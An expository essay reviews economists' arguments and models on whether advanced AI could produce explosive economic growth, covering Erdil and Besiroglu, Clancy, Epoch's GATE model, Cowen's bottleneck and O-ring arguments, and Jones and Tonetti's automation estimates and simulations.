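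The paper puts human energy use at about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth in one passage and at a ten-thousandth in another. The second figure is nearly right, since people use about 20 terawatts and the planet receives about 174,000. Using a hundred times as much energy would take just over 1% of the sunlight. If the energy came from nuclear reactors instead, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so heat might become a problem before supply did.

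Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometers. That leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, but only by building over every farm and forest. Without gains in efficiency, growth of 30% a year would use up the space in 16 years, so land would permit only a short burst of explosive growth. As for capital, China has grown by 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in single years, and Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help to double the single-year rate to 30%. That is plausible, but China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere.

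They also point out that automation could continue for decades before growth rises sharply. Suppose that machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year for a century, that AI labor is unlimited, and that ρ is −1. Growth is 2% in the first year and still only about 4% halfway through. It passes 30% when about 8% of the tasks remain, and then rises very fast, because automating each remaining task removes a limit on everything else. In the main case of Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, and growth stays at 2% forever. The two cases look identical at first, so we can't tell which is right from a long period of automation without faster growth.

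Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections in all. They judge it unlikely that regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation, problems in controlling AI, or errors in economic statistics would block explosive growth, and very unlikely that any of the other four would. Small probabilities add up, however. If "unlikely" meant 15% and "very unlikely" 5%, and the objections were independent, the chance that at least one of them held would be 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because AI that is good at getting around one obstacle will probably be good at getting around others. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI that can do nearly everything people do arrives in that time, and call anything below 20% unreasonable. (In their introduction they describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it was his overall estimate. His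 conditional figure was 60%.)

### Two critics

The economist Matt Clancy had given such a low estimate a few months before the paper appeared. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate that *Asterisk* magazine published in June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would run at ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, and Clancy gave 10 to 20%.

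Clancy's main evidence is the twentieth-century record that Aghion, Jones and Jones set out to explain. Workers replaced by machines moved to other jobs, and rising wages made it more profitable to automate the remaining work, so the level effect should have been visible in American growth, but it was not. Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine did a narrow job and took a lot of human engineering to fit into a factory, while an AI that could do whatever a person can could take over many jobs at once. This is a good answer if such AI exists, and it also means that the century of evidence counts for less on both sides.

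Clancy predicts "a billion little bottlenecks". An AI with a robot body might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the training data would appear only that fast. Crops take a season to grow, drugs need clinical trials, and plumbers need licenses. He does not think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he expects them to accumulate. Industries without bottlenecks would grow quickly, but their output would become cheap and make up only a small share of GDP.

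Besiroglu makes much the same case about experiments as *Think Twice*. He argues that AI could design them better, simulate some of them and run many at once. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs together instead of launching one rocket a year and learning from each explosion. That works if they can think of the right hundred designs in advance. He says engineers can often learn as much from some number of parallel experiments as from a series, but he doesn't estimate how many. Clancy fairly calls these replies speculative, though he never estimates how much his own bottlenecks would reduce growth.

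*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, criticizes the growth models. In the simplest one, growth lasts forever if *d* is exactly 1, fades if it is slightly less, and explodes if it is slightly more. FAI regards explosive growth as an artifact of this sensitivity to *d*. But Erdil and Besiroglu need only a *d* above 0.68, which is a wide range. FAI's better objection is that this range depends on the figure of 0.32 for research, which FAI expects to fall toward zero as good ideas run out. At zero, explosive growth would require a *d* above 1, which is implausible, so the first argument would fail. The argument from cheap AI workers would be unaffected, because it does not rely on research.

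FAI also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but eventually its customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza do not help make those. This argument is good for specialized machines but weaker for AI that can do any job, which could switch to hamburgers as easily as a cook can. Finally, FAI points out that consumers have only 24 hours a day. This must matter at some point, but GDP includes investment as well as consumption, so building power plants and factories could keep growth high for years. FAI expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time and not to a sustained 30%.

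### GATE, and a partial concession to Kelly

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment buys chips and AI research, the resulting computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks are complements, so ρ is negative, and AI gradually turns labor into an input that can be accumulated.

In the model, land and natural resources enter through a formula with σ = 1, so they can slow growth but never cap it. The model also assumes that AI has no effect on general technology, which Epoch thinks may make the results too conservative. But it leaves out the supply of data, and Epoch warns that this may make automation look too fast, especially where collecting data requires physical experiments.

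Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the GATE model surges more easily than they had expected. The skeptical hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* said the default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Growth comes this early partly because GATE has a single planner who makes the best possible investments for everyone. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* notes that uncertainty can keep real investors from spending so much up front. Epoch AI also says in *Epoch impact report 2025* that the model still needs calibrating with real data, so the 23% is better read as a consequence of the assumptions than as a forecast.

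Also in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which agrees with Kelly that research takes more than thinking. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, which include preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. They concluded that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. The AI results in mathematics the following year are consistent with this, since mathematics requires no lab work.

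Kelly expected slow change because physical work would still be needed. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to do the physical work too, and they think this would matter more than automating research. They estimate that formal research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988, or 0.4 percentage points out of 1.9, and that about half came from giving workers more capital. But firms buy new machines partly because research has made them better. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, research also accounts for half of the growth in general productivity, so its true contribution to labor productivity growth could be closer to half than to a fifth.

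Erdil and Barnett also apply the bottleneck argument to AI research. In a software-only explosion, AI researchers would keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil and Barnett object that progress also requires experiments, which need computing power. If σ between research work and computing power were 0.7, as one study found for labor and capital in American manufacturing, the speedup would end before it reached tenfold. The CES formula with equal weights gives a ceiling of about five. The same σ gave gains in the thousands in the table above because the bottleneck there was only 5 or 10% of tasks and people could move into it, whereas the stock of chips here is fixed.

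One counterargument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps with small tests, but less with finding out whether a method works at the scale of the largest models. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and call a software-only explosion unlikely rather than impossible. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast interview, Erdil and Besiroglu likewise doubt an intelligence explosion but expect the economy to double every year or two. By then they had founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in the growth prediction.

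## 2024 to 2026: Cowen's human bottlenecks and the estimates of Jones and Tonetti

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, expects AI to raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. He trusts AI researchers on what AI will be able to do, but on how fast it will spread he trusts the people who study how new technologies spread. He made his case in *Tyler Cowen*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and set it out point by point in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Many experts are also optimistic about AI but cautious about growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

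### Slow sectors and drug approval

Cowen begins with the Baumol effect. He guesses that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up half of the American economy, though this is a high estimate because public schools count as both government and education. He also guesses that organizations that fail to use AI well will take about 30 years to disappear, and suggests that anyone who doubts this sit in on a university committee planning how to use AI in the curriculum.

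Growth can be high at first even if a large sector is slow. If half the economy grows by 2% and the other half by 40%, total growth in the first year is 21%. Growth falls later, as the fast half's output becomes cheap. How much people gain before then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two halves. Suppose the fast half's output became unlimited over 30 years while the slow half's stayed the same. Total output would double at σ = 0.5, which is 2.3% a year, but would rise by only 19% at σ = 0.2, or 0.6% a year. Cowen gives no value for σ, but his estimate of half a point fits only if σ is very low or if the fast sectors are also slow to use AI.

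Patel objected that costs rise in slow sectors because workers are scarce, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that other things would then limit growth, including energy, regulation and people who don't want their world to change. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water even though the necessary intelligence is not scarce. This shows that intelligence is not enough, but those places also lack money, and AI labor would provide some if it raised output.

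His clearest example is medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. In the interview he says that a drug that would have taken 20 years might take ten, with clinical trials and regulation still at the end. If the same number of drugs enter development each year, that change is a level effect, which doubles the number arriving each year for a decade before it returns to normal.

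But Cowen considers only the number of ideas, not their quality. About one in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials succeeds. If AI raised that to two in ten by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

Cowen also notes that electricity took up to 40 years to spread and that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, though he admits he cannot explain why growth has been so steady. When Patel brought up China's decades of 10% growth, Cowen answered that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. He adds that interest rates and share prices showed no sign of a rapid transformation, but those prices are evidence of what traders believed in 2024 and 2025, not of bottlenecks.

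Cowen says that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would transform the world over 30 or 40 years. That increase would not do so by itself, because an economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is only 16% larger after 30 years and 22% larger after 40 than it would otherwise have been.

### Kremer's O-ring model

Cowen's most extreme argument is that people will be the weakest members of any team that includes AI. He appeals to the O-ring model, in which, as he puts it, the worst performer can set the productivity of the whole group. In basketball, for example, opponents can keep shooting over the worst defender. He argues that once people are the worst performers, most of a better AI's extra intelligence is wasted when it works with them.

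Michael Kremer published the model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Making a product takes several steps, and each has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the product's full value that survives that step. The qualities multiply. With ten steps of quality 0.9, the product is worth

0.9^10 = 0.35

of what a perfect one would be. If AI perfects nine of the steps and a person still does the tenth at 0.9, the product is worth 0.9. Its value has risen 2.6-fold although the person is no better than before.

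Cowen's version is much stronger than Kremer's formula. If the worst step determined the result, perfecting nine steps would achieve nothing, because the product would be worth 0.9 both before and after. This case corresponds to the CES formula with σ = 0, while multiplying qualities corresponds to σ = 1. Kremer's model has a ceiling only because no step can be better than perfect.

The worst-performer rule does describe speed, since a production line moves at the pace of its slowest station. Cowen's drug example works this way. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains the O-ring idea in the same terms.

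In Kremer's formula, the remaining person also becomes more valuable as the other steps improve. Raising the tenth step from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.04 to the product's value when the other nine are at 0.9, and 0.10 when they are perfect. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 growth model, gives a real example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Higher pay also gives employers a stronger reason to automate the rest of the job.

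Cowen's other evidence is that people with higher IQs earn only slightly more. But that comparison covers a narrow range of ability and one worker at a time. Patel had asked what a company could do with a thousand copies of its best engineer, which the comparison doesn't measure.

### Coding and software releases

Coding is only one step in releasing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and ship it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI lets programmers write 2.8 times as much code, but companies release only 1.3 times as much software.

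Such figures would show a bottleneck but provide little information about σ. If coding was half of the work of releasing software, the CES formula predicts that 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases when σ = 0.3. If coding was only 30% of the work, the formula predicts the same increase when σ = 0.7. The figures would rule out a strict worst-performer rule, though, because under that rule releases would not have risen at all if something other than coding had been the weakest step.

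### What past automation implies about σ

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure the bottleneck from American history. Their results have changed from draft to draft. Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, splits the growth of total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain) into two parts:

productivity growth = b + capital's share of income × (m − p).

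Here m is the rate at which machines get better at the tasks they do, p is the rate at which people get better at theirs, and b is p plus all other improvements. For American private business from 1950 to 2023 the figures are

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

Machines therefore improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this accounts for nearly all productivity growth. A firm gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when machine and worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later productivity growth would have been lost, even with the old machines improving as fast as they did. (The January draft put the loss at essentially all of it, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk in February,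 attributes around half of past growth to automation.)

To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti called this method the weakest part of their January draft. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

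Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies of the elasticity between capital and labor mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than that elasticity, because firms also respond to higher wages by handing whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labor look more substitutable than tasks are.

Their other evidence is that computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. This supports a σ below 1 but not any particular value. At σ = 0.3, if computers' output of a fixed set of tasks rose tenfold relative to total output, their share would fall more than 200-fold. Computers must have kept most of their share by taking on new tasks.

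The historical accounting also counts against the σ of 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu favored. Labor's productivity in the CES formula rose by 2.3% a year. Crowding workers into fewer tasks contributed x/(1 − σ) to that growth, where x is the 1.7% automation rate. At σ = 0.3 this contribution is 2.4%, which leaves the −0.1% for b. At σ = 0.7 it is 5.7%, so b would have been at most −3.4% a year, and it is hard to believe that people and technology in general got worse that fast. If the automation rate were half as high, however, b at σ = 0.7 would be −0.5%, which is much less implausible. Better data on how many tasks machines have taken over would therefore help determine σ.

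### A gain of 19% or 138%

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI made the output of some tasks unlimited and nothing else changed. Let s be those tasks' share of all costs. In the CES formula Y^ρ is a sum, and each group of tasks contributes a part of it equal to its share of spending. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, the automated tasks' part vanishes, which leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum. Output therefore rises by a factor of

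(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, the version of Jones's essay published in summer 2026 includes an example in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives the same figure with s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2.

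Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)), gives an output gain of 138% for the same case, if f, the share of tasks left to people, is also their share of costs. Output rises to 2.38 times its old level instead of 1.19 times. The results differ by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − s), here 2, because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the freed inputs into the remaining tasks, which then get twice as much of everything. Jones and Tonetti leave the freed inputs idle.

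Over 20 years, the smaller gain would add 0.9% a year to growth and the larger one 4.4%. The gap widens as AI automates more, and is a factor of ten when 90% of costs are automated, whatever the value of σ.

In the short run it is better to assume that displaced workers stay idle, since an accountant cannot become an electrician in a week. In the long run that assumption is hard to defend, and Jones and Tonetti drop it in their own growth model, where workers do move to the remaining tasks. But workers can't replace missing buildings and machines. Suppose cognitive labor earns half of all income, manual labor a sixth and capital a third. If every cognitive worker takes up manual work and the capital stock stays the same, output at σ = 0.2 rises by 32%, and capital then earns almost all income. Raising output much further requires investment, which is possible but takes years.

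### Slow explosions

For the future, Jones and Tonetti simulate a loop. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines faster than people, so that firms automate more tasks. They consider three possibilities for the last tasks:

- People always keep 3% of tasks. Growth speeds up for a long time and then falls toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.
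- The human share shrinks toward zero but never gets there.
- Machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes.

If machines keep improving at their historical pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Output in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. That figure was 19% in the January draft and 15% in the slides for Jones's talk on 1 May.

In a faster scenario, every machine improves as quickly as those in the computer industry, whose advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 (13% in the May slides), and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some tasks. But the simulated economy is already growing by 4.2% a year at the start, about twice as fast as the real one, so the dates are best read as counts of years from when machines everywhere begin to improve that quickly.

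When the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, the outcome depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi). It is roughly

Φ ≈ [p + x/(1 − σ)]/g,

where g is the initial growth rate of total output, about 3%. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth tends to Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The historical pace of improvement gives a Φ of 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year even the slow scenario tends to growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long time. If ChatGPT's automation rate were twice the true one, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth 1.3%. At σ = 0.5, Φ would be about 1.3, and growth would explode. The slow start is therefore a much firmer result than anything the model implies about the next century.

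Jones explains the slow start by pointing out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. This is an odd choice of bottleneck, because deciding what to test is thinking, and AI may well learn to do it. Testing the hypothesis would have been a better example. Jones's warning about danger is more convincing. Because a chain fails when any one link breaks, AI could do great harm, for instance by hacking the financial system, long before it brings great benefits, which require every link to work.

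### Replies to Jones and Tonetti

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to the January draft, Dominic Coey praises the historical work but doubts that the model captures what is new about AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim innovation at bottlenecks. That is true, but companies have had those reasons for a century. Nursing and teaching have become steadily more expensive, yet inventors have found few ways to automate them. Aiming at bottlenecks would speed up growth only if AI also made those problems easier to solve.

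Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. In the Jones and Tonetti model, machines are already perfect substitutes for people at any task they can do, and investment increases their number. Digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so the proposal amounts to a prediction of faster automation. His suggestion that AI might change the idea production function itself goes further. If AI helps scientists combine old results, φ rises, and so does Φ. He offers no estimates and concedes that replacing a model requires another model.

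The blog Bayesian Investor predicted in July 2026 that growth would reach at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti had listed jobs that people will probably still do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. σ between human and automated tasks would then no longer matter, and growth would be limited by things like energy.

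In the Jones and Tonetti model, too, full automation leads to explosive growth even when σ is low, so the dispute is about when the robots this requires will arrive. On that question, Bayesian Investor relies mainly on AI's rapid progress on computer tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's research agency held a race for them in 2005.

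Building the robots might take less time than inventing them. Today's industrial robot systems cost $100,000 each. At that price, one for each of America's 164 million workers would cost about $16 trillion, or nearly three years of all American investment. If the robots worked as promised in 2030, the cost of building them would not rule out very fast growth by 2040.
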